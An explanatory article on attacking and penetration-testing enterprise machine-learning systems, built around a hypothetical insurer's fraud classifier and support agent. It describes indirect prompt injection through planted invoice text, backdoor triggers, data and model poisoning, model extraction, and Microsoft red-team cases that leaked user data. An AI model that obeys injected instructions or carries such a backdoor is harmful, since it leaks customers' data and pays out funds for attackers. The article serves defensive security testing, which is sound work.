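# Penetration testing and layered security for enterprise machine-learning systems

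## How a company's machine-learning system is built and attacked

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. Hired testers look for ways around the system's security, within agreed limits, and report what they find to the owner. Companies have long bought these tests for ordinary software, and some now buy them for systems that use machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Security teams also combine several different controls so that an attacker does not succeed just because one fails. This is called layered security, or defence in depth.

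A machine-learning model is a trained program that consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm adjusts them until the model's answers fit the examples. An attacker can steal a password or exploit a bug in the server, as with any software, but can also tamper with the examples, the inputs or the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks that exploit machine learning's dependence on data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy as AI 100-2 E2025, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list that edition.

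A hypothetical insurer runs two models, a fraud classifier and a customer support agent. The classifier scores each new claim based on the amount, the garage, the claimant's history and the written account of the accident. Claims that score above a threshold go to a human investigator. The insurer retrains the classifier every month on claims it has settled. The support agent talks to customers in a chat window. The insurer built it by taking an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and training it further on old customer conversations. The agent can use internal tools to look up a policy, change an address, open a claim and pay small refunds. In the NIST taxonomy, the classifier is predictive AI and the agent is generative AI, and some attacks apply to only one of them.

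### From the first record to the running model

Building the system starts with collecting data. Customers, garages and doctors write the claims that the classifier will learn from, so its behaviour will depend partly on people the insurer has no particular reason to trust. The support agent uses a downloaded model, and somebody else collected the text for that model, probably from a great many websites. Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers of such models publish key details about their sources. Some large datasets are only lists of links to other people's servers, so an attacker who buys a lapsed web domain on such a list can change what the next person to download the data gets.

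Labelling comes next. A claims adjuster marks each settled claim as honest or fraudulent, and the classifier is trained to match these labels. Fraud that nobody noticed therefore enters the training set labelled as honest, even if no attacker has tampered with the labels.

The insurer then stores the labelled claims, and its data engineers clean and combine them. The environment where they work needs more protection than a software development environment usually gets. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, points out that ordinary developers can test on fake records, whereas a model has to learn from real and often sensitive ones. Outside software also runs in the same environment, including data-processing libraries and the training framework, and a malicious component could get at both the records and the model's parameters.

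During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the records. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways to train a model by what the company takes from outsiders. The company may train from scratch on data it gathered elsewhere. It may fine-tune, which means it continues training a downloaded model on a smaller set of its own data. Or it may have a contractor do all the training and return a finished model, whose accuracy the company can check on data it held back. The insurer trains its classifier from scratch and fine-tunes its agent, so only the agent depends on training done by outsiders.

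The finished parameters go into a model registry, a store of numbered model versions. Deploying a model means connecting one of these versions to live inputs, so anyone who can replace the file in the registry can replace the model. To deploy the agent, the insurer also gives it a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), a collection of internal documents from which it can retrieve passages, and the tools. OWASP's guide recommends protecting such a document collection like training data, since both control what the model does.

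After the classifier passes a claim, an adjuster pays it and records it as honest, and the next month the company uses it to train the next version of the classifier. A customer with access only to the public claims form can therefore eventually add data to the training set.

### Reach and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they can control and what they know. An attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs to the running model, the model's parameters, or the source code of the training software. With a generative model, the attacker may also control a resource that the model reads while running, such as a web page or an email. Many attackers can only send queries and look at the answers.

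Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker with black-box access can query the model but knows little or nothing else about it. One with white-box access can inspect its weights and code and, in the NIST definition, also knows the training data. Grey-box access covers the many cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

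The insurer's two models sit at different points on this scale. A claimant learns whether the claim went through but never sees the score. The agent runs on an open-weight model, so an attacker can download the same model, study it, and try attacks on the copy first. Fine-tuning will have changed the insurer's version somewhat, but attacks often transfer from one model to another. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) mentions an attack that worked on all ten Android apps chosen to represent a large population of structurally similar apps.

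### Attacks on the running model

Four of the main attack classes need no access to training. They begin once the model is in service.

Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it, often by a change too small for a person to notice or care about. The attacker must control the input, which every claimant does. A fraudster might reword the account of an accident, or split one large repair bill into two, until the claim falls below the threshold. With black-box access this takes trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker could easily send that many to an online image service but not to an insurer as claims, so a fraudster would do better to practise on a substitute model of their own. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email filter in much the same way. Real attackers may not need mathematical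 techniques. The taxonomy describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images.

In model extraction, an attacker learns a deployed model's design or parameters by sending it queries, usually many of them. According to results that Vassilev and colleagues cite, an attacker cannot make an exact copy, and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in theory. Researchers have nevertheless stolen simpler models from several online services and recovered part of the internal structure of large commercial language models. Attackers often steal a model as a step towards another attack, since a good copy lets them move from black-box methods towards white-box ones.

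Privacy attacks extract information about the training data, or about other material the system can see. In membership inference, for example, the attacker asks whether one particular record was in the training set, relying on the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on records they have trained on. Query access to the running model is usually enough. If the insurer trained a model only on disability claims, then confirming that a neighbour's record was in the set already reveals something medical. (The NIST taxonomy files model extraction under privacy too, because it treats the model's own parameters as confidential.)

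The support agent can be attacked through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, so an attacker can write material that the model treats as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later, such as a repair invoice with a line in white type asking for another customer's address. The attacker then needs to control only one document and doesn't have to talk to the agent. The harm depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only answer questions may give a wrong answer or reveal private information, while the insurer's agent could also pay a refund.

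### Poisoning and its three kinds

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker has to reach the data before or during training, but the damage appears only afterwards. OWASP's guide lists several places where an attacker can tamper with the data: the database that stores it, the transfer into that database, the data's supplier, and data entry in the live system. Insiders can use most of these routes more easily than outsiders.

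Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, but Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which industry named it the biggest worry in deploying machine learning. Three documented cases help to reconcile these claims, because all involved systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the family. The insurer's classifier also keeps learning from what the public sends it, but more slowly and with an adjuster in between.

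Because the adjuster assigns the label, a claimant can write the claim but not its label. Poisoning the training data under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. Planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned records than it would if the attacker controlled the labels. A dishonest employee in the claims department can also change the labels.

Availability poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning in their survey, lowers a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a disgruntled employee reverses the labels on several thousand settled claims. The next month, the classifier flags so many honest customers that investigators stop reading its alerts. This crude attack usually shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures, but a tester would want to check that the claims used to measure accuracy did not come from the same corrupted database.

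Targeted poisoning changes how a model handles chosen cases and leaves the rest of its behavior mostly unchanged. For example, a fraud ring planning a few staged collisions through one garage might first spend months filing small, genuine claims through that garage, with similar parts and wording. Adjusters correctly mark these claims as honest, and the classifier learns to pass claims like them. The ring can then submit the staged claims without specially altering them. Because the attack involves so few claims, the model's overall accuracy may barely change.

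The remaining kind plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Here the ring puts an odd phrase, say "the indicator was still ticking", into many honest claims until the classifier associates it with honesty. Any fraudulent claim containing the phrase then gets a low score, while claims without it get their usual scores. The attacker has to control both the training data and the live input, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require this. Once the backdoor is in place, the ring can use the trigger on future claims and could also sell it.

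OWASP's guide gives another example, in which poisoned images train an autonomous missile to attack houses with white crosses on their doors. A test set would be unlikely to contain such houses. OWASP calls this targeted poisoning, but under the NIST definitions it is a backdoor attack, with the cross as the trigger.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the insurer's claims or conversations. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters directly, for instance by publishing a doctored open-weight model and waiting for companies to build on it. The backdoor may survive the insurer's own fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite some attacks in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning by later users and others in which they persisted through additional safety training.

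### Flaws in code and effects in parameters

Suppose testers discover that a customer can read other people's files by changing a number in the web address. The fault is in the insurer's code, so a programmer can find where the check is missing, add it, and run the attack again to confirm that it now fails.

A poisoned classifier can't be fixed by adding a missing check, because training has turned the ring's claims into small adjustments to many parameters, the same ones that hold what the classifier learned from everybody else's claims. Deleting the poisoned claims from the database does not change a model that has already learned from them. The insurer has to retrain without those claims, which requires knowing which ones they are, or try to repair the existing parameters. The problem is also harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's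 weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. They also cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be told apart from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The classifier is supposed to learn associations between wording and honesty, and the planted one is another of these. Chen and Babar consider the weaknesses of learning algorithms to be inherent limitations that nobody can yet fix completely.

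A downloaded model can contain both malicious code and harmful weights. OWASP reports that public model collections have repeatedly carried files with malicious code that is hidden in the storage format and runs when a company loads the model. A scanner can check the file for suspicious commands and reject it before loading. The same scanner may miss harmful behavior that an attacker put in the weights, because the file is valid and the weights are just numbers.

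## What a penetration test is and what its report claims

The insurer could look for flaws like the missing file check by paying someone to break into its web portal. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST as SP 800-115, explains how testers do this by imitating real attacks, often with the tools that attackers use. The guide is old for a computing manual, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the standards that set out best practice for these tests.

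*Penetration testing*, a UK government skill definition, describes a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security. Companies usually want to buy that assurance, but testers spend their time looking for ways in, and it isn't obvious how much assurance a company has gained when they find none.

### Four phases and a loop

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing, the company and the testers set goals, management gives its approval, and the two sides agree the rules of engagement, a document that sets out what the testers may attack, how and when. Company policy normally forbids breaking into its systems, so the testers need this document as authorisation. The guide's template covers the test's boundaries, assumptions, risks and schedule, and the names of the people involved. The two sides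 should also agree what to do if the testers find a real intruder. The guide recommends that the testers stop work on the affected systems while the company responds.

In the discovery phase, the testers gather information about the target, for example by searching public records for the names of machines and staff, or by scanning a network to see which services respond. They then compare what they found with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. An automated scanner makes this comparison much faster than a person, but a person may notice a new or obscure vulnerability that is missing from the scanner's database.

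During the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the vulnerabilities they suspect. A successful attempt confirms the vulnerability. If the attempt fails, they move on to another one. Throughout the test, they keep logs and update management. At the end, they write a report that describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a fix.

A successful attack often sends the testers back to the discovery phase. Suppose the insurer once set up a server where garages could upload photographs, and then forgot about it. The testers find it from the internet, see that it runs outdated software with a published flaw, and break in. The server holds nothing of value, but from it they can see internal machines that were invisible from outside. They start scanning again and find a script containing a password on one of those machines. The password opens the store where adjusters keep customers'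 medical reports.

Most penetration tests look for such combinations of weaknesses. The old server held no customer data and the password was useless to anyone outside the network, so a scanner rating each separately might have called both low risks. Scarfone and colleagues warn that such ratings can leave an assessor falsely confident, and they consider penetration testing a more reliable way to judge the combined risk of several weaknesses.

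### Where the testers start

In an outsider scenario, the company tells the testers little more than which network addresses they may attack, and they have to learn the rest from public sources and whatever the firewall lets through. In an insider scenario, they start behind the firewall with the access of an ordinary employee, or sometimes an administrator, and try to gain more. A company that wants both usually has the outsider test done first, because testers who have already seen the internal network know more than an outsider would.

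The company also has to decide whether to warn its own IT staff. If the staff know, they can help limit disruption and may learn by watching. Scarfone and colleagues call this overt testing and describe it as cheaper, less risky and more common. In covert testing only senior management knows, which gives a better picture of the company's everyday security. Scarfone and colleagues note that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an announced assessment and put them back afterwards. But covert testers must work slowly to stay unnoticed, and they usually get in through the most basic weakness and leave many others unexamined.

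### What testers usually exploit

Scarfone and colleagues sort most of the vulnerabilities that penetration testers exploit into eight categories. These include insecure settings, wrong permissions on files and directories, flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), poor input validation, and buffer overflows. With poor input validation, a web form might pass a visitor's text straight into a database query, letting the visitor run database commands. In a buffer overflow, a program fails to check the length of its input, and an attacker uses the excess to run code with the program's privileges.

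The remaining categories involve programs that have more privileges than the person using them. An attacker may plant a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) to trick such a program into changing a system file. The attacker may also exploit a program that mishandles file descriptors, the numbers the system uses to track files, or exploit a race condition by acting while the program briefly runs with special privileges.

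All eight are faults in code or configuration, not in what a model has learned from its training data. The guide's definition of a penetration test is broad enough to cover an attack on the insurer's fraud classifier, which is arguably a security feature of the claims system. But a tester who works from this list will mostly test other parts of the system, and the baseline skills the guide lists are knowledge of networks, operating systems, known vulnerabilities and ways to evade detection. A company that wants its models tested will therefore have to ask for that explicitly and check that the testers know how to do it.

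According to the guide, a penetration test takes a lot of skilled labour and can damage working systems or put them out of action, because it uses real attacks. Experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Companies therefore often forbid certain tools or allow them only at certain hours, and testers can stop before a step that would do harm. Real attackers accept none of these limits and can take as long as they like. Because of the cost and the risk, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that one test a year may be sufficient, with cheaper scans in between. The insurer's classifier changes every month, so a yearly test would cover one version out of twelve.

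### Other exercises that resemble a penetration test

Companies and suppliers use the words "test", "red team" and "audit" loosely, so a company may buy one when it thinks it is buying another. The three are used to answer different questions and require different access.

| Exercise | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Which known weaknesses seem to be present? | A network connection to the machines, or an account on them |
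| Penetration test | Can these testers get past the system's security, and how far? | Whatever the rules of engagement grant, from a list of addresses to an administrator's account |
| Threat-led exercise | Could the attackers most likely to target this organisation succeed? | Critical systems in live use, and intelligence about those attackers |
| Model evaluation | How does the model do on a chosen set of tasks? | Usually queries alone, sometimes a version with fewer safeguards |
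| AI red teaming | Can someone who is trying to make the model or system misbehave do so? | Queries at least, and the surrounding software if that is in scope |
| Audit | Are the company's claims true, and do its practices meet a standard? | Internal records, staff and systems |

A vulnerability scanner compares a machine's responses with a library of known signatures. It therefore misses flaws not in the library, and it often reports flaws that do not exist. A penetration tester determines whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it.

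Threat-led exercises are most developed in finance. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a standard for red-team tests on live production systems, and UK regulators have a similar scheme called CBEST. According to *TIBER EU*, a page from CREST, which accredits security testers, the team copies the methods of real attackers whom threat intelligence has identified as a danger to the institution. EU law requires significant institutions to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). A team that follows one attacker's likely route will probably examine fewer components than a team hired to list as many flaws as possible, so a short list of findings from the first team is not evidence that the second would have found few flaws.

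A model evaluation need not involve an attacker. The insurer runs one when it measures what share of known frauds its classifier catches on claims held back from training. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on how badly the system could behave.

An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is the broadest of these exercises. They propose that frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models) have their safety and security claims independently verified, and their systems and practices assessed against relevant standards. Auditors may read board minutes or interview staff as well as query the model. For security and misuse risks, Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing to be a core part of the work, so a penetration test can be one component of an audit.

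Different authors define "white-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues use it for access to a model's weights, activations and architecture, and class training data, source code and documentation separately as "outside-the-box" access. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker also knows the training data. If the insurer signs a contract for "white-box testing", the testers could reasonably expect access to the claims database or not, so the contract should list the items they will receive.

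### The dispute over AI red teaming

AI red teaming is adversarial testing of how an AI model or system behaves. It may also include attacks on the computers around the model or system. Researchers disagree about whether AI red teaming is part of cybersecurity, and some doubt it deserves the trust companies and policymakers place in it.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of the red teaming that security teams already do. It reviews 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. Each group apparently tested the part of the system that the other ignored. An attacker who wants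 a refund from the insurer's support agent could exploit either the language model or the payment tool behind it. The paper adds that components that are secure individually can still be vulnerable in combination.

The review shows what researchers publish, and commercial teams may well do more. Still, the argument that attackers don't care which half they attack seems right as far as it goes, and it supports sending a team that can attack both.

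Sinha and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that AI and ordinary software differ in kind. People who hold it want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate bug-bounty rules, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, where they say that AI failures are often opaque, emerge in ways nobody predicted and have no known fix. But they show that security teams have dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry has responded to Spectre by patching the particular attacks it knows about and adding safeguards around the rest. Security methods may therefore carry over to AI even where the vulnerabilities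 are different.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that AI teams concentrate too much on flaws in the model and should learn from cybersecurity. But they define red teaming more broadly than Sinha and colleagues, who treat imitating an adversary as its defining feature. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming back to Prussian war games and understand it as a way of challenging a plan's assumptions, which needs lawyers and managers as much as engineers. They think it should start before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the company retires the system. At the insurer, they would want someone to ask whether adjusters have come to rely so heavily on the classifier's score that they no longer read the claims. A team that imitates fraudsters might never ask this, since no attacker is involved.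 But an exercise that covers every assumption behind a system is very hard to scope, and its report would be harder to check than a list of attacks that worked.

Feffer and colleagues (2024) asked in the title of a paper whether red teaming for generative AI is a silver bullet or "security theater", a show of security that reassures people without protecting them. (Feffer also co-authored the paper by Sinha and colleagues, so it is possible to have this worry and still want closer ties with cybersecurity.) Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite the paper for the point that red teaming is not a well-defined practice, since the name can cover any procedure that might uncover harmful capabilities. They argue that claims about the safety of large language models have become acceptable because companies visibly carry out such procedures, and that the procedures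 cannot deliver the guarantees people want. Majumdar and colleagues are more hopeful and see the problem in the follow-up. They consider red teaming a performance if nobody tracks the issues, fixes them and checks the fixes.

Despite these criticisms, red teaming can be useful. A team that gets the support agent to reveal a customer's address has found a real problem, whatever the exercise is called. The criticism that red teaming is theatre is strongest when a company announces that it has red-teamed a model but doesn't say who did the testing, what they could access or how long they had.

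### What findings and clean reports establish

A penetration tester who has read another customer's file has shown that a route to the file exists, and the insurer can confirm this by repeating the steps. The finding's scope depends on where the tester started. If the tester had an employee's account, the route is open to employees and to anyone who steals an employee's password, but perhaps not to a stranger on the internet. The risk rating beside the finding is a judgement that people can dispute.

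When the report contains no findings, the insurer knows only that these testers did not find a route in within their scope and time. A route may still exist through a component that was out of scope, or may have needed another month's work to find. Brundage and colleagues note that if testers get in easily, the defences are unlikely to withstand real attackers of similar skill and effort. But if a team imitating a state's hackers fails to get in, they add, real state hackers might still succeed, since imitating them well is difficult and expensive.

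A clean report is evidence that a flaw is absent if the testers could have found it. Suppose the insurer thinks its portal is as likely as not to have a certain kind of flaw, and that the testers would find the flaw nine times out of ten if it were there. Out of 100 such portals, 50 have the flaw, and the testers miss it in 5. They also find nothing in the 50 portals without it. Of the 55 clean reports, 5 come from portals with the flaw, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. If the rules of engagement had kept the testers away from the portal, the chance would still be 50%. The value of a clean report thus depends on how likely the testers were to find the flaw, and a company rarely has a measured figure for that. For behaviour hidden in a model, the figure may be very low for statistical reasons.

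A clean penetration test can justify fairly high confidence that familiar flaws are absent. According to guidance carried by the security aggregator Cybertzar, a well-scoped test can give confidence that the products and controls tested are configured according to good practice, and that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a penetration test with a visit to the doctor to check for conditions like high blood pressure. The comparison also applies to clean results, since a normal blood pressure reading is good news about blood pressure but doesn't make an eye test unnecessary.

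Brundage and colleagues say that penetration testing complements and builds on in-house security work but cannot replace it, even though testers can reveal critical vulnerabilities that highly qualified in-house teams have overlooked. Part of the reason is that testers can report that the old upload server lacked a patch, but somebody at the insurer has to install the patch, find out why nobody had noticed the server, and look for other machines with the same problem. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this search for root causes because one missing patch often points to a weakness in how the company manages patches generally. They also advise checking that each fix works, and note that a retest can confirm this only if it repeats the original test exactly. Meanwhile the insurer keeps changing its code and retraining its classifier, and for most of the year only its own staff are in a position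 to notice a new flaw.

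## What a penetration test can find in a machine-learning system

The insurer's models run on ordinary computers, so testers with ordinary skills can find many of the ways an attacker might reach them. The OWASP AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI security, recommends applying standard security controls to the complete AI system, including the stores that hold training data and models, because it is still an IT system. For example, the insurer could give its testers an ordinary employee's account and put the claims database, the training servers, the model registry and the support agent in scope.

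### Weaknesses around the model

The testers look first at the storage folder from which the classifier's monthly training job reads settled claims. The owner of a cloud storage folder decides who may read it and who may write to it, and a busy engineer may give everyone both rights to get a project finished. If the testers can change files in this folder from a clerk's account, so can the clerk and anyone who steals the clerk's password. Any of them could add or delete claims, or reverse labels.

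Data scientists often write and run code in notebooks, which are web pages connected to a powerful machine with access to the data. Larger training jobs go to a cluster, a group of machines that accepts jobs over the network. Some notebook servers and clusters will run code for anyone who can connect to them. Testers who reach one can run a harmless command, such as printing the machine's name, to prove that an attacker could run code on a machine with access to the data and weights. The attacker could probably then read customers' records, copy the model or change the training script.

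The training pipeline also needs its own keys and passwords to fetch the data, start the job and publish the finished model. People leave these credentials in notebooks, scripts and logs, and the testers check what each one gives access to. A lost pipeline credential can be worse than a lost employee password because it may work at every stage from the database to the registry. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, attackers are also harder to detect when they use legitimate credentials. In the insurer's logs, changes made with a stolen pipeline key could look like the monthly retraining.

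The testers check whether malicious code in a model file would run by putting a test file where the insurer's engineers keep downloaded models. When loaded, the file does nothing except contact a server the testers control. If the server receives the contact, an attacker who gets the insurer to load a file can run code on the machine that loads it. Digital signatures and safer file formats help against this. The test does not examine the weights of the models the insurer already uses.

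The testers check whether they can upload a new version to the model registry and change which version is live. They can upload a copy of the current classifier under a test name and confirm that they have permission to make it live, without doing so. An attacker who could do both could replace the classifier without poisoning any claims.

Outsiders may be able to influence training without breaking in. Suppose the agent's chat window asks customers to rate each answer, and the insurer fine-tunes the agent on well-rated conversations. If the form accepts a thousand ratings from one visitor, that visitor can choose some of the agent's training data. The adjusters' labelling screen has a similar weakness if any adjuster can relabel any claim without a colleague's approval. A vulnerability scanner would probably miss both weaknesses because the software works as its programmers intended.

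The agent also reads documents while it runs. If the insurer stores garages' invoices in the same collection as its internal guidance, the testers can upload an invoice stating that the helpdesk closes at 4:17 on Tuesdays and then ask the agent about opening hours. If the agent answers "4:17", an outsider can alter what it tells customers without changing its weights.

Finally, the testers check whether an outsider can make the agent use its tools. They create two fictitious customers and upload an invoice for one of them, with an instruction in it to look up the other's address. If the agent follows the instruction, outsiders can use its tools with its permissions, which are wider than their own. The damage depends on what the tools check. A refund tool that pays only to the card on file limits the loss even if the model remains easy to manipulate.

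The testers should repeat this last attack many times and report how often it worked. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) point out in *AVISE* that a single run is not enough to judge a model's security because its outputs vary. Their testing tool includes 25 conversations in which the user conceals a harmful request, and all nine recent language models they tested were vulnerable to varying degrees. The tool uses another language model to classify whether each attack worked, with 92% accuracy, so a person should still check the results.

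### Proving write access without poisoning anything

An attacker can change what the classifier learns if they can alter the stored claims, the training job reads those claims, and no check in between rejects the alteration. The testers can confirm these three conditions without altering a real claim or training a model.

The testers prove write access by adding an empty file with an agreed name to the folder and recording the time. They then read the training job's configuration to confirm that the job uses the folder. To find out whether any check would reject a change, they add one dummy claim with a policy number that cannot exist, and the insurer runs only the steps that clean and combine the data. If the dummy claim appears in the prepared dataset, changes made in the folder can reach training. The insurer deletes the claim before the real job starts.

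The testers should report only what they established. If they added the empty file but never looked at the training job, they have shown only that someone can write to the folder. If they also followed the dummy claim into the prepared dataset, they have shown that someone with a clerk's account could feed the classifier false records. They still would not know how many false records a working backdoor needs. The insurer could measure that by poisoning a copy of the pipeline, but it doesn't need the number to decide that clerks should not be able to write to the folder.

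The same dummy claim can help show whether the insurer's defenders would notice an intruder, but this part of the test has to be covert. Afterwards, the insurer checks whether the new file raised an alert, whether anybody read it, and how long they took to respond. If the testers' file sat in the training folder for three weeks and nobody asked about it, a fraudster's file would probably have gone unnoticed too.

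A quick response is less informative, because an empty file with an odd name is easier to spot than two hundred plausible claims. Staff who watch for unexpected changes to the folder may catch an intruder there but miss poisoned claims submitted through the public claims form, because those look like ordinary claims.

The rules of engagement should specify which folders the testers may write to, the format of the dummy records, the date of the next training run, and who must remove the records before then so that they aren't used as training data.

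### Why some tests belong on a copy

Testing the classifier for evasion means sending it many fraudulent claims written to get a low score. If the test runs on the live system, the claims that succeed can end up in next month's training data labelled as honest. The more claims succeed, the more they can damage the model. The support agent has the same problem if the insurer fine-tunes it on recent conversations.

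The insurer could tag the test claims and remove them before retraining, but it would have to find every one, including those an adjuster had copied, merged or corrected. It is safer to test a copy of the model and the surrounding software in an isolated environment, with no connection to the payment system or the real training storage. The testers can then send thousands of claims, let the copy retrain on them and watch what happens, and the insurer can delete the whole environment afterwards.

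Testing on a copy of the system has drawbacks. Real claims contain medical details, so the insurer may have to fill the copy with masked or invented records, and the classifier may behave differently on them. Permissions can also differ, so a folder that every employee can write to on the live system may be locked on the copy, or the other way round. The security staff are also unlikely to be watching the copy's alerts. The insurer should therefore test write access and detection on the live system, using harmless dummy records, and test hostile inputs on the copy.

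### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

On 26 November 2025, OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide, which it calls the first open, community-driven standard for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. The guide covers more than security because OWASP considers security alone an insufficient goal. AI systems also fail through bias, invented answers and gradual loss of accuracy, which OWASP says conventional security testing cannot address.

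The guide sorts its 32 tests into four layers. Fourteen cover the application, meaning what users and other programs can do through the system's interfaces. Seven cover the model's behaviour under attack and on unfamiliar data. Six cover the infrastructure, including the supply chain and plug-ins, and five cover the data. The table groups the main security tests and all five data tests by what a tester would have to examine, assuming that a normal engagement covers the running system, an employee's account and a copy of the system for risky tests.

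| Layer | Suits a normal engagement | Needs access to training data, weights or the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, disclosure of the system prompt, limits on an agent's actions, model extraction | Explainability, where it depends on the model's internals |
| Model | Evasion and membership inference through queries, and runtime poisoning on a copy | Poisoned training sets |
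| Infrastructure | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion on a copy, plug-in boundaries, theft of a model during development | Poisoning during fine-tuning |
| Data | Exposure of training data, theft of data from the running system | Diversity and coverage of the dataset, harmful content in it, consent and data minimisation |

The two poisoning tests in the right-hand column are the ones a company is most likely to assume it has bought. A tester with an employee's account can report that the training folder is writable, but this is only part of testing for poisoning. The tester must also examine the records already in the folder to report anything about them.

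The application layer also includes tests for bias, hallucinations, toxic output and people's over-reliance on AI. These tests need little special access, but a penetration tester may not be trained to judge the results.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends agreeing in advance which layers of an AI agent to test and how deeply, and reporting any untested category of threat as a finding. The report to the insurer might state that training-data poisoning was not tested. Without that statement, a manager could easily think the testers had looked for poisoning and found none. The guidance also advises combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing, because a server that provides an agent's tools may also have ordinary web vulnerabilities.

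### What Microsoft's red team found

The best published account of such combined testing is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). By October 2024, the Microsoft team it describes had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 of the company's products. The paper concludes that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better, and that the most effective attacks usually combine several weaknesses across the whole system.

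In one operation, the team wrote prompts in a language for which models have little training data and used them to learn the names of the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. When they ran the script, it extracted private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand.

In another case, the testers exploited ordinary software rather than a model. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. By uploading a specially made video file, the testers could make the application's server send requests to internal machines that outsiders could not reach. This type of attack, called server-side request forgery, has been known for years. The developers fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment with no network access. A penetration tester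 might find a similar flaw in the insurer's photograph upload server.

Prompt injection was harder to fix. In several operations, the team hid instructions in documents to change a model's behaviour and to extract private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that better input handling and training can reduce this risk but not remove it. They advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that a model given private information may reveal it. A tester of the insurer's agent should therefore spend as much time on what the agent's tools will do as on how to fool the model.

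Bullwinkel and colleagues present lessons and five case studies, so their paper can't show how often each kind of flaw occurs. It also comes from the company that makes the products it discusses. None of the case studies concerns training data, and the success of simple attacks on running applications is not evidence that their models were free of poisoning.

### Cases from MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's catalogue covers a wider range of cases. It describes how intruders move through a network towards model registries, notebooks and training pipelines, and how they may leave behind poisoned data or altered models to keep their influence after losing access. It also rates the maturity of techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE recently added a filter for these ratings, along with new case studies. The case studies include both real attacks and exercises,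 so readers need to check which they are reading.

One red-team exercise targeted a Microsoft Azure service. According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS cases, the team used the target model and its data to prepare misleading inputs offline, which is a white-box attack. They tried the inputs through an exposed programming interface, then used them successfully against the live service. If testers can copy a model out of the insurer's registry, the insurer should expect that attackers could attempt the same attack.

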